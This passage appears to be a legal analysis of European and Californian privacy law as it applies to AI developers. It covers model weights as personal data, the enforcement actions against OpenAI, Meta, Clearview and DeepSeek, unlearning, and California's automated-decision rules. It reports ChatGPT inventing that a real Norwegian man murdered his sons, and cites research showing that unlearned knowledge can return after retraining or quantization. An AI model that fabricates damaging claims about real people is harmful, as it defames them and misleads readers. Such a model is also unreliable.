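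England's High Court had decided the other way in Getty's case against Stability AI, the maker of an image generator. It held that the model's weights had "never contained or stored" a copy of a protected work. The conflict is smaller than it looks because, as Taylor Wessing (2025) points out, the English court accepted that memorisation can happen but had no evidence that the model had memorised any of Getty's works.

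The Court of Justice may not resolve this soon. Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the Court, gave his opinion in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google on 3 November 2026 (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He discusses the trained model but considers the questions about training inadmissible, because nothing suggests that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles.

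These rulings undermine the claim that a model cannot contain text because it consists of numbers, but they do not settle whether a model is personal data. The Munich court required only that technical means could make the work perceptible, while the GDPR test is whether anyone is reasonably likely to use those means. A model could therefore contain an unlawful copy of a song and still be anonymous. It could also contain someone's home address, which is personal data but is not protected by copyright.

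### Legitimate interest as a ground for training

A developer needs a legal ground for using personal data to train a model, whether or not the finished model contains any. Asking millions of people for consent is rarely practical, so developers mostly rely on legitimate interest. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB explained how authorities should assess that ground in three steps. They check whether the interest is legitimate, whether the developer needs the data to pursue it, and whether people's rights outweigh it.

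The interest must be lawful, clearly described and real rather than speculative. Developing a chatbot to assist users or improving fraud detection can qualify.

The developer needs personal data for that interest only if it could not achieve its aim with a model that involves none. If it does need some, the authority should ask whether the amount is proportionate and whether a less intrusive method would work as well.

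In the balancing, much depends on whether people could reasonably expect the training. Relevant circumstances include whether they made the data public themselves, what privacy settings the website offered, and whether they even know that the data are online. A sentence in a privacy policy is not enough to create the expectation. A developer can improve its position with safeguards that go beyond its legal duties, for example by:

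- replacing names and email addresses in the training data with invented ones
- letting people opt out without giving a reason
- waiting for a while between collecting the data and using them, so that people have time to object
- leaving out websites that object to automated collection

The opinion does not address sensitive data, which is the most awkward problem. Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits processing such data, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that if a company collects a mixed dataset as a whole and cannot separate the contents, a single sensitive item brings the whole dataset under the prohibition. Any large collection of web pages or social media posts contains sensitive items.

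### The Cologne ruling on Meta

The Cologne court had to apply these rules quickly, because Meta had announced that from 27 May 2025 it would train its AI on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of adult users in the EU. A consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an injunction, which the court refused on 23 May after only a summary examination.

The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in an AI assistant adapted to regional habits. It saw no equally effective alternative to using the posts. The EDPB had accepted that legitimate interest can justify training, and the court thought this would mean little if judges set conditions no developer could meet.

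Meta first announced its plans in June 2024, and the court held that users who posted publicly from 26 June that year should have expected their posts to be used for training. The court did not expect this of users who had posted earlier, but thought they were protected well enough because they could make their posts private or object. It acknowledged that people who appear in someone else's posts have neither option. It still decided in Meta's favour, partly because the posts were already public and Meta had removed some identifying details.

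The reasoning on sensitive data is the weakest part of the judgment. The court accepted that the training data would include sensitive information about third parties and that no exception covered it, but held that the prohibition on processing such data would apply only once the person concerned asked Meta to remove it. The court borrowed this idea from a ruling about search engines, and also relied on the EU's ambition to lead in AI. A search engine can remove a link when someone asks, but the court itself noted that data can be deleted from a trained model only to a limited extent. It said it would have to consider referring the question to the Court of Justice if the dispute went to a full trial.

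The hearing also showed how divided the regulators were. Ireland's DPC, which supervises Meta, had not prohibited the training. According to Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025), the Hamburg commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, wanted to keep Meta from training on the data of people in Germany for at least three months. He dropped the plan after the judgment. heise's *Urgent decision* reports that even Fuchs thought Meta could lawfully use what users had published since mid-2024. The judgment is final, but the parties could still bring ordinary proceedings.

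The Council's note of April 2026 states that data protection authorities have already confirmed that developers can rely on legitimate interest. This is fair as a general rule, but a developer that collects data from the whole web would not necessarily win as Meta did. Meta could notify its own users and offer them a form for objecting, while most people whose data come from web pages have no contact with the developer and may never hear of the training.

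### When the training was unlawful

If a developer had no legal ground for training, an authority can fine it, restrict the processing or order it to erase data or, in serious cases, the model itself. It is harder to say whether other companies may go on using the model, and the EDPB distinguishes three scenarios.

If a developer processed personal data unlawfully to build a model, and uses the model while it still contains personal data, the data protection authority has to decide how far the original breach affects the later use. If the developer relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis for running the model, the breach counts against the developer, because people are less likely to expect the use of data that it had no right to process.

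In another case, the model contains personal data and a different company uses it, such as the vendor in the loan example. The vendor must make an appropriate check that the developer did not train the model unlawfully. It should consider where the data came from and whether a court or an authority has found a breach. How thorough the check must be depends on the risks to the people whose data was used in training. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must declare that the system complies with data protection law, but the EDPB does not regard the declaration as conclusive.

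Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* objects that a company would need considerable effort to examine how another company trained its model. In practice, a small vendor can read the developer's documentation and search for rulings against it, but this will probably reveal only breaches that an authority has already dealt with.

In the third scenario, the developer trains the model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then does not apply to the operation of the model, so the earlier breach does not affect it. The authority can still act against the developer for the training, and a company that uses the model still needs a legal ground for any new personal data it enters, such as a loan application. This rule gives developers a good reason to invest in anonymisation, but it also lets their customers benefit from data that the developers used unlawfully.

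On the Hamburg view, every language model would fall into the last scenario without the developer having to prove anything.

### What depends on the answer

If a model is personal data, whoever holds it as a controller needs a legal ground for keeping it, even if nobody runs it. The controller must protect the weights as it would a customer database and follow the GDPR's rules when sending them outside the EU. People can ask what data about them the model contains and demand that the controller correct or erase that data. A developer that publishes the weights discloses personal data to anyone who downloads them, and would also have to justify that disclosure.

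Some of these duties are hard to carry out because nobody can search a model's weights for a name as they would search a database. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that cannot identify a person in its data does not have to answer most of that person's requests unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. For a language model, that could be a prompt that brings out the person's details. The EDPB suggests that developers let people report such prompts, so that the developers can reproduce the problem and try to remove the information.

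If the model is not personal data, the developer remains responsible for the training and for any service it runs, as a controller or a processor. But once the developer has passed the weights on, it has no GDPR obligations for what happens to them. If a downloaded model produces a false criminal record for someone, that person can still complain about the output, because a false statement about an identifiable person is also personal data, but the complaint would have to go to the company that runs the model. That company can block the answer in its own product, but thousands of other copies of the model would still produce it.

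Classing the weights as personal data would solve only part of this problem. The developer would have to justify publishing them and, under Article 19, tell each recipient about any erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A developer that lets people download its model anonymously does not know whom to tell. Many recipients are private individuals, and the GDPR does not apply to their purely personal or household activities.

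## What enforcement has made developers change

European regulators have mostly acted against developers that run their models as services, because no authority can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The Italian Garante was the first to act, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The Italian ban on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, learned of the bug from the press and opened an investigation that soon went beyond it. According to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Garante suspected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no legal ground for training on that data, produced false information about people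 and did nothing to check users' ages.

On 30 March the Garante's president issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so the Garante could act without waiting for a lead authority.

On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI took nine measures. Several of them also had to work for people who had never used ChatGPT, because their data could be in the training set. OpenAI had to:

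- publish a notice about the training and show users a link to it before they registered
- give people a way to object to the use of their data for training
- let people correct false information about themselves, or have their data erased if correction was technically impossible
- stop treating its contract with users as the legal ground for training, and choose consent or legitimate interest
- ask users their age and plan a stronger age check
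- run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante

On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the demands due by then, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. It had published the notice, added forms for objecting and chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis. Its age check accepted whatever date of birth a new user entered. OpenAI said only that it was still researching how to correct personal data, and that people could write to it or use the form for objection and erasure. In September it hired a company called Yoti to check ages, partly by estimating them from selfies with an average error of 1.79 years, which is large enough for a twelve-year-old to pass easily for thirteen.

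### The fine and its grounds

The Garante opened proceedings for a fine on 26 January 2024 and published its decision that December. It fined OpenAI €15 million, which Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, puts at 1.58% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2023. The fine had five grounds:

- OpenAI had reported the March 2023 data breach only to the Irish authority, expecting it to inform the others.
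- It could not show that it had settled on a legal ground for training before it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.
- Its privacy notice was only in English, was hard to find and did not tell people that their data might be used to train the models.
- It had no age check when the Garante intervened.
- It had run newspaper notices and an interview with its chief technology officer instead of the campaign the Garante had ordered, without agreeing the content first.

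The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, on television, in newspapers and online, using a power it had never used before.

On training, the Garante found only that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis in time. Many accounts suggest a broader finding. The Cross-Border Data Forum, for instance, writes that the Garante found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis. The Garante left the Irish authority to decide whether legitimate interest could justify the training, so even after the fine, no authority had decided whether OpenAI's training was lawful. The Garante also sent Ireland the complaint about false information, because it considered that breach to be ongoing.

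### Why the Court of Rome annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision. The judge accepted OpenAI's first argument, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case, and did not examine the other nine. The court therefore did not rule on the training or the size of the fine.

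The reasoning in Tribunale di Roma (2026) depends on two dates. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug. The Irish DPC formally recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante opened its proceedings. From then on the one-stop-shop applied, with the DPC as lead authority.

The GDPR has no rule for what happens to a pending case when a company acquires an EU establishment. The court followed a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which the case passes to the new lead authority unless another authority has already made a final decision. The Garante had started its case lawfully but did not decide it until November 2024, so it should have sent the file to Dublin in February of that year.

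The Garante had tried to avoid this result by keeping the cases about breaches that were over, such as the failure to report a data breach, and sending those about continuing breaches to Ireland. It pointed out that the EDPB's opinion concerns "mainly" continuing breaches. The judge took "mainly" to imply that the opinion covers other breaches too. She also thought the distinction was unworkable, because an authority would have to work out whether a breach had ended before it knew whether it could hear the case, and a company could face several authorities over the same conduct. Other national authorities had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland, which she took as confirmation.

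Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, argue that the judgment may leave no authority able to act. The court explained why the Garante lost its power but not how Ireland could have gained power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that about a dozen authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. If it opened one and had it recognised a month before the first fine, every pending case would have to move to the new lead authority, which might be unable to punish the earlier conduct.

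This objection is serious for the data breach, because OpenAI's 72 hours for reporting it ran out the day before the Irish subsidiary existed. It is weaker for the training, because OpenAI has trained many models since February 2024 and the DPC can examine those without needing any power over earlier conduct. According to the EDPB's opinion, the new lead authority also continues the existing case, which suggests that the board expected it to take over the whole file.

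The Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court, the Corte di Cassazione, when PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) appeared in June. In late November, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) listed no appeal after the annulment.

Ireland does not appear to have announced a formal inquiry into OpenAI's training either. The Data Protection Commission (DPC)'s annual report for 2025 lists new inquiries into a children's hospital, TikTok and X, but none into OpenAI. The work with OpenAI that the report describes concerned ChatGPT Agent, which can book tables or compare flights for users. After the DPC's review, OpenAI rewrote a help page and added a warning that users should watch what the agent does.

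### Fines and bans against other developers

No court appears to have annulled two Italian fines on developers of generative AI. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million on grounds similar to those against OpenAI. Luka had not identified a legal ground for its processing by February 2023, its privacy notice was inadequate and it had no age check. The Garante also opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained its model. In July 2026 it fined Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000. *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, 2026) lists a late data protection impact assessment and poor protection of minors among the reasons. Both fines are small, and neither settled whether a developer may train on data from the web. Uber was told to pay far more, €825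 million, in August 2026, but that was for how it used software on its drivers.

Clearview AI, an American company, is a different kind of developer from Luka and has received much larger fines. It collected billions of photos from the web for a search engine that finds people by their faces. Between 2022 and 2024, the Italian, Greek, French and Dutch authorities imposed fines and penalties of about €96 million and ordered it to delete the data of people in their countries. Clearview has no office in the EU, denies that the GDPR applies to it and has apparently not paid. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria.

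Clearview's case suggests that OpenAI's Irish subsidiary partly shields the company from regulators but also makes fines against it easier to collect. A company with no presence in Europe may face many fines that nobody can collect. Once it has a subsidiary, employees and bank accounts in Dublin, a regulator can enforce a decision against it, although the company then deals with a single regulator and a decision may take years.

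A ban can work better than a fine against a company that will not cooperate. In January 2025 the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy, after the company claimed that European law did not apply to it. The chatbot disappeared from Italian app stores, and the Cross-Border Data Forum reported in March 2026 that the ban was still in force. But the order does not stop an Italian company from running DeepSeek's published weights on its own computers.

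In August 2024 the DPC went to court over the training of X's Grok models and got an unusually fast result. X agreed to stop using the public posts it had collected from Europeans between 7 May and 1 August that year, and in September it made the promise permanent. The promise did not settle whether X could train on other posts, so in April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into that question. The DPC was still gathering information at the end of the year. In February 2026 it opened a second inquiry, into sexualised images of real people that users had made with Grok.

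Companies have also challenged large fines outside AI, sometimes successfully. PPC Land cites an estimate that courts have annulled, or companies are still contesting, almost 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018. Some contested fines may still stand, including the largest, Meta's €1.2 billion fine over data transfers, which is before the Irish courts. When a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's €746 million fine in March 2026, it largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law but objected that the regulator had not assessed whether the company was at fault. According to noyb, a critic of the DPC, companies have paid only 0.6% of the fines Ireland has issued.

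### What companies changed anyway

Regulators have nonetheless changed how AI companies behave, as even the Cross-Border Data Forum accepts, and Italy's ban on ChatGPT is the clearest example. Within a month of the ban, OpenAI published a notice, accepted objections and introduced an age check, none of which it had done in the four months before. It was losing the whole Italian market while the ban lasted, so it had a commercial reason to act quickly. By contrast, the fine that came 19 months later was for conduct that OpenAI had mostly already corrected.

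Regulators have also delayed product launches and model training. Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot in June 2023 after the DPC said it had not received enough information about data protection, and released it a month later with extra controls. Meta put off training its models on Europeans' public posts from June 2024 until May 2025, and used the time to improve its notices and safeguards.

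LinkedIn changed more of the training itself. In March 2025 it told the DPC that it would start training its own models on European members' data that November. After the DPC objected, LinkedIn reduced the types of data it would use and shortened the period they came from. It also improved the measures that keep out data from members under 18 and added filters for pages likely to contain sensitive information, such as trade union groups. The DPC required LinkedIn to report on how well the safeguards worked within five months of starting the training. The DPC said only that it saw no need to intervene further for the time being.

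The timing of these interventions affects what they can achieve. LinkedIn had not yet trained its models, so they would never learn from the data it excluded. OpenAI had already trained the models behind ChatGPT when the Garante acted. OpenAI's new notice and forms gave people more information and some control over future training, but the existing models still contained whatever they had learned. The Data Protection Commission's most recent intervention also came before training. According to its statement of 4 December 2026, several companies had given up plans to train on private messages and promised not to train on sensitive data such as health records.

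On this evidence, informal pressure has done more for users than the fines have, but it leaves other developers with few published decisions to follow. It also works only on companies that, unlike Clearview, want something from the regulator, usually permission to launch without a dispute.

### False statements about real people

The Garante's demand that people be able to correct what ChatGPT says about them was the only one OpenAI could not meet, and it is still the hardest to meet. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and a controller must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. This is difficult with a language model because it has no entry that an employee could overwrite, as a bank employee could overwrite a wrong date of birth.

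In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian authority about OpenAI on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to the Irish authority that September.

The second complaint concerned a Norwegian man who had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. He had never been accused of any crime. The answer also contained correct details, including his home town and the number and sex of his children, so a neighbour might well have believed it. In March 2025 noyb asked the Norwegian authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the statement and adjust the model.

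By then ChatGPT could search the web, and it had stopped calling the man a murderer. Noyb argued that the false information could still be inside the model. It also directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Irish subsidiary does not make the decisions about ChatGPT. That argument could matter well beyond Norway, because the EDPB said in February 2024 that a company's EU headquarters counts as its main establishment only if it decides why and how the company processes data. Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision by early December 2026.

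OpenAI's usual defence is that it warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The EU regulators' joint task force on ChatGPT accepted in 2024 that the purpose of training is not to provide accurate information, but noted that users are likely to take the answers as accurate anyway. A warning helps someone asking for a recipe, but it does little for a person harmed by a false answer about them, such as a man whose employer reads that he killed his children.

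What OpenAI would have to change depends on why the model makes the statement. If the model has memorised a false newspaper report, its weights encode the falsehood, and removing it could help. But a model can also invent a crime that appears nowhere in its training data. Lindsey and colleagues found a plausible mechanism for this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model declined to answer questions about unfamiliar people. Internal features that respond to familiar names switched off this refusal, and when this happened for a name the model had little other information about, it made up an answer.

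Erasing a person's data would not stop a model from inventing a crime about them, and might leave it with even less information to draw on. It would be better to make the model respond that it lacks the information, or to give it a reliable source. A developer can get some idea of whether a model has learned a false association or is inventing its answers by asking the same question 100 times with web search turned off. If 60 answers name the same crime, the model has probably learned a false association, whereas if 60 answers all give different stories, it is inventing them.

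### Filters, retraining and unlearning

The easiest remedy is an output filter, which leaves the model unchanged but checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks certain names or statements. In December 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. They included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had falsely described as a convicted criminal, and Guido Scorza, a member of the Garante's board. A filter can stop harm within hours, but a crude one also blocks true statements and affects everyone with the same name. A more careful filter might block only statements linking a person to a crime, but it would have to recognise every way of phrasing them.

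Retraining is the most thorough remedy. The developer removes the person's data and trains a new model without it. Meta used about 7 million hours of computing on specialised chips to train Llama 3.1 70B. At $2 an hour, repeating that for one erasure request would cost about $14 million. Developers can instead collect requests and apply them to the next model they already planned to train, which costs very little extra. The person may then have to wait many months, and the developer has to find every copy of the person's data, including pages that give a nickname or only a job title.

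Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the same result without starting again. The developer takes the finished model and continues to train it, partly in reverse. If L measures how badly the model predicts a text, a simple version adjusts the weights to minimise

L(texts to keep) − λ × L(texts to forget)

The first part preserves the model's general abilities. The second, weighted by λ, rewards the model for predicting the unwanted texts badly. The model retains the texts if λ is too low and starts to produce nonsense on related subjects if it is too high.

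A model that no longer repeats a text may still contain it. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) by applying unlearning to a set of facts and then retraining the model on some of them. They chose facts that could not be guessed from one another, so if unlearning had removed them all, retraining on some should not have restored the rest. But the model recovered 88% of its original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining.

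Information can also come back by accident. Companies often quantize models, which means storing their weights with fewer digits, to run them on cheaper hardware. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) that models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average when the unlearning methods were designed to preserve the models' abilities. After quantization to four bits per weight, they retained 83%. These methods change each weight very little, so rounding can undo the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.43 to 0.41, both values round to 0.4.

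Newer methods do better. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues trained a partly scrambled copy of a model to imitate the version that had undergone unlearning. The copy learned the behaviour it was shown but not the knowledge that unlearning had left hidden in the original. In small experiments, it resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained without the data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. That is an improvement, but it is still far too much computation for a single request.

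With a hosted chatbot, a person can probably expect no better than a filter now and the removal of their data from the next model, and an authority could reasonably accept that as "every reasonable step". The case is harder when the developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove a filter. Experiments by Deeb and Roger and by Zhang and colleagues suggest that they could often reverse unlearning too. The developer would have to do most of the work before publication, when it can still leave people's data out of the training set.

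### Orders to delete a model

The strongest remedy is to make the developer delete the model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required this in several settlements. Its best-known early case was against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition, kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and used customers' pictures to develop technology that it sold to businesses. Under a settlement announced in January 2021, the company had to delete former users' photos and any models it had developed, even in part, with face data from the app.

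Two later cases extended the remedy:

- In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms built with data from its diet app for children. The FTC alleged that it had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission.
- In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for security. Its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. It had to delete the images and any models developed from them, and tell other companies that had received the images to do the same.

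The Rite Aid settlement is the most relevant to supply chains because Rite Aid had bought its system from vendors. The FTC's order was against Rite Aid, which deployed the system, but it extended to data and models that other companies held.

A company may be willing to pay a €5 million fine to keep a valuable model, but an order to delete the model takes away what the company gained by using the data unlawfully. It can still keep much of that benefit if it has already replaced the model. Everalbum, which had by then renamed itself Paravision, said its latest face recognition model did not use data from the app.

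All of these models served a narrow purpose, and the companies agreed to the terms. The FTC does not appear to have made any developer delete a large general-purpose model, and its recent policy makes such an order less likely. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the agency to review earlier investigations and orders that might burden AI innovation. That December the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. That order had not required Rytr to delete a model, but setting it aside suggests that the agency has become more reluctant to restrict AI products. The FTC still enforces the rules on children's data, which were the basis of its case against WW.

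No EU authority appears to have ordered a developer to delete a trained generative model, although the EDPB's 2024 opinion says authorities can. They have ordered the deletion of data, such as Clearview's photos and the mathematical descriptions of faces it derived from them. The Garante's 2023 demand to OpenAI also concerned erasing individuals' data.

Proportionality is probably the main obstacle to ordering a model's deletion in Europe. Under the FTC's wording in Everalbum, one unlawfully used photo would be enough to require deletion. A European authority has to choose a measure that fits the breach, and a court would ask why it had not accepted a filter or a retrained model instead. The argument for deletion would be strongest if a developer had built most of a model from data it plainly had no right to use, such as stolen medical records. Even then, if the developer had published the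 weights, the order would remove only the developer's own copy.

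## How laws outside the EU treat developers

Like the GDPR, most privacy laws outside the EU hold the organisation that uses a person's data responsible for automated decisions about that person. California and Colorado also require the company that supplied the system to give its customers information about it. California's requirement is in its privacy regulations, while Colorado's is in a separate statute, which replaced a much stricter one that never took effect.

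### Which decisions California covers

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA) applies to for-profit companies that meet certain thresholds, such as annual revenue above about $26.6 million. Its terms "business" and "service provider" correspond roughly to the GDPR's "controller" and "processor". In 2020 voters approved a ballot measure that created a regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which later took over writing the act's regulations.

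The CPPA first asked for comments on its rules for automated decisions in February 2023, published a formal draft in November 2024 and adopted the final text on 24 July 2025, according to its *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. The resulting *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) have been in force since 1 January 2026, but the rights described below start a year later.

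The regulations cover automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning technology that processes personal information and replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Substantial replacement means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. European regulators set out a similar test in their guidelines on Article 22, but California's test is part of the binding text. Spreadsheets and calculators are not ADMT unless a business uses them to replace a human decision.

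A "significant decision" is one that results in someone getting or being refused:

- financial or lending services
- housing
- a place in education, or a qualification
- work or pay, including hiring, promotion, suspension and dismissal
- health care

Advertising does not count. The rules on allocating work protect only employees, so a driver who is an independent contractor could probably use the regulations to question a suspension or a rate of pay, but not how an app assigns rides.

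The refused loan applicant would get much less from these rules than the list suggests, because the CCPA exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main federal law on financial privacy. That includes most of what a consumer writes on a bank's loan application. Federal credit law does entitle refused applicants to the main reasons for the refusal, but the CCPA exemption makes a job applicant a better example for California. Suppose a retailer uses a vendor's software to score job applicants and automatically rejects those with low scores.

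### Notice, opt-out and access

Before using the software on applicants' data, the retailer must tell them its specific purpose for doing so, which kinds of personal information affect the output, and how it uses the output to decide. It must also describe their rights to opt out and to ask for information. If an applicant opts out after the processing has begun, the retailer must stop using the software on their data within 15 business days.

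But the opt-out has large exceptions. A business does not have to offer it if people can appeal to a human who considers what they submit and can overturn the decision. For hiring and admissions, a business does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the technology only to assess a person's ability to do the job or the course, and the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers allocating work and setting pay. The retailer could probably rely on the hiring exception until someone showed that the software did not work. Under that exception, the rejected applicant would have only the right of access.

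That right is fairly strong. The retailer must explain in plain language how the technology processed this applicant's information to produce an output about them, and how the retailer used that output to decide. The regulations suggest giving the applicant the output itself and the parameters behind it. The CPPA's *Notice of Modifications to Proposed Text* (2025) lists the EU Court of Justice's Dun & Bradstreet judgment among the materials the agency relied on when it revised the draft.

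California's rules on trade secrets differ from that judgment. A business may leave trade secrets out of its answer without first showing them to an authority or a court. If it refuses all or part of a request because of an exception, it must explain why, but nobody else weighs the applicant's interest against the company's unless the agency investigates. A vendor that regards the weight of each factor as a trade secret could leave the applicant with little more than a list of factors.

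### When training needs a risk assessment

California also requires businesses to assess certain processing before they start it, much as the GDPR does with the DPIA. Businesses must weigh the risks to people's privacy against the benefits, and the stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks outweigh its benefits. A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision must always do this assessment.

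A business must also carry out an assessment if it processes personal information that it intends to use to train automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, or to train technology that recognises faces or emotions, verifies people's identity or profiles them by their physical characteristics. The regulations give the example of a technology provider that extracts faceprints from photographs to train a face recognition system. The vendor in the hiring example would need an assessment if it trained its software on the records of past applicants, even though it does not use the software to hire anyone itself. The GDPR has no equivalent provision that mentions training.

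How this applies to the developer of a general language model is less clear. "Intends to use" includes permitting, or planning to permit, others to use. The phrase could refer to use of the training data, but if it refers to use of the finished system, a developer whose terms allow customers to make hiring decisions with its model might need an assessment. A developer could reduce its exposure by banning such decisions in its terms.

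Probably the more important limit is that the CCPA does not treat lawfully public information as personal information. Many of the web pages used in training therefore fall outside the rule, though it still covers private conversations with a chatbot.

California's legislature has also dealt with whether a model can hold personal information, a question that divided European regulators. The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* notes that, since 1 January 2025, the statute's definition of personal information has included AI systems that can output it. A business therefore cannot argue that a model holds no personal information merely because it consists of numbers. The exclusion for public information also applies, so the change helps someone whose private messages a model has memorised more than someone whose details came from a public website.

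The main dates are:

- **1 January 2026:** businesses must assess any new high-risk processing before they begin it.
- **1 January 2027:** businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions must provide notices, opt-outs and access.
- **31 December 2027:** businesses must have assessed high-risk processing that they began before 2026 and are still carrying on.
- **1 April 2028:** businesses must send the agency information about the assessments they made in 2026 and 2027.

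An executive must attest under penalty of perjury that the business did the assessments. The business tells the agency how many it did and what kinds of data they involved, and must supply the reports themselves within 30 days if the agency asks for them. The business must review each assessment every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change.

### What a supplier must tell its customers

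Section 7153 is the part of the regulations that binds suppliers. A business that makes ADMT available to another business for a significant decision must give that customer "all facts available to the business" that the customer needs for its own risk assessment. The retailer has to describe the software's logic in that assessment, including its assumptions and limitations, so the vendor must supply those facts if it has them. A small employer would not need bargaining power to get them. A European savings bank lacks this help when it writes a DPIA about a model it bought.

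The duty has several gaps:

- It covers only ADMT that was trained on personal information. A vendor whose staff wrote the scoring rules by hand owes nothing under this section.
- It covers facts the supplier already has. A vendor that never tested its software on older applicants has no results to hand over, and section 7153 does not make it run the test.
- The supplier must itself be a "business" under the CCPA, which excludes small companies and those that do not decide how to use anyone's personal information. A vendor that trained on applicants' records would normally qualify if it is large enough.
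- It depends on how the customer uses the product. If the retailer's recruiters really review each application, the software is not ADMT, and the vendor does not have to explain it.

A developer may not be covered at all if it supplied a general language model to a vendor that built a hiring product on it. The vendor does not decide whom to hire, so it is unclear from the text whether the developer has still made ADMT available "to make a significant decision".

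Other rules partly fill this gap. A service provider, such as a company that runs the model on the retailer's behalf, must help the business answer requests for access and cooperate with its risk assessment. Since January 2026, a separate Californian statute, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether the data contain personal information. But a retailer will not learn from this summary how the model treats job applicants.

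### What California removed from the draft

The agency cut the rules back considerably between the 2024 drafts and the final text, and the cuts affected developers at least as much as deployers.

| | 2024 drafts | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Included technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision | Only decisions without human involvement |
| Decisions covered | Also insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services | The five areas listed above |
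| Training that requires a risk assessment | Technology that could be used for significant decisions, as well as deepfakes and generative models | Technology intended for significant decisions or for certain kinds of identification and profiling |
| Opting out of training | A right, without exceptions | No such right in the ADMT rules |
| Supplier's duty | Covered AI as well as ADMT, with further disclosures | Only ADMT for significant decisions, and only facts the supplier has |

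The largest loss for individuals was the right to opt out of having their data used for training. In a fact sheet on its 2024 draft, the CPPA listed training among the uses for which a business could claim no exception to this right. Under that draft, a person could have stopped their data from being used to train a hiring system even if they had never applied for a job with a company that used it.

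The agency gave mostly practical reasons. It wanted to simplify implementation "at this time", concentrate on riskier uses and bring the rules closer to those of other jurisdictions. It also said it might widen the definitions later. Business groups had argued that the agency was exceeding its powers. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, complained that the draft encroached on work the legislature and governor were already doing on automated decisions. The agency denied exceeding its mandate, but removed every reference to "artificial intelligence". IAPP reports that technology companies, civil society and Governor Gavin Newsom lobbied heavily before the board approved the text by five votes to none.

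A wish to align with other laws could reasonably explain the new definition of automated decision-making technology, since Article 22 of the GDPR has a similar limit. It does not explain the changes to the rules on training, because the GDPR covers training on personal data whatever the model is for. Cost and political pressure seem more likely reasons for those changes.

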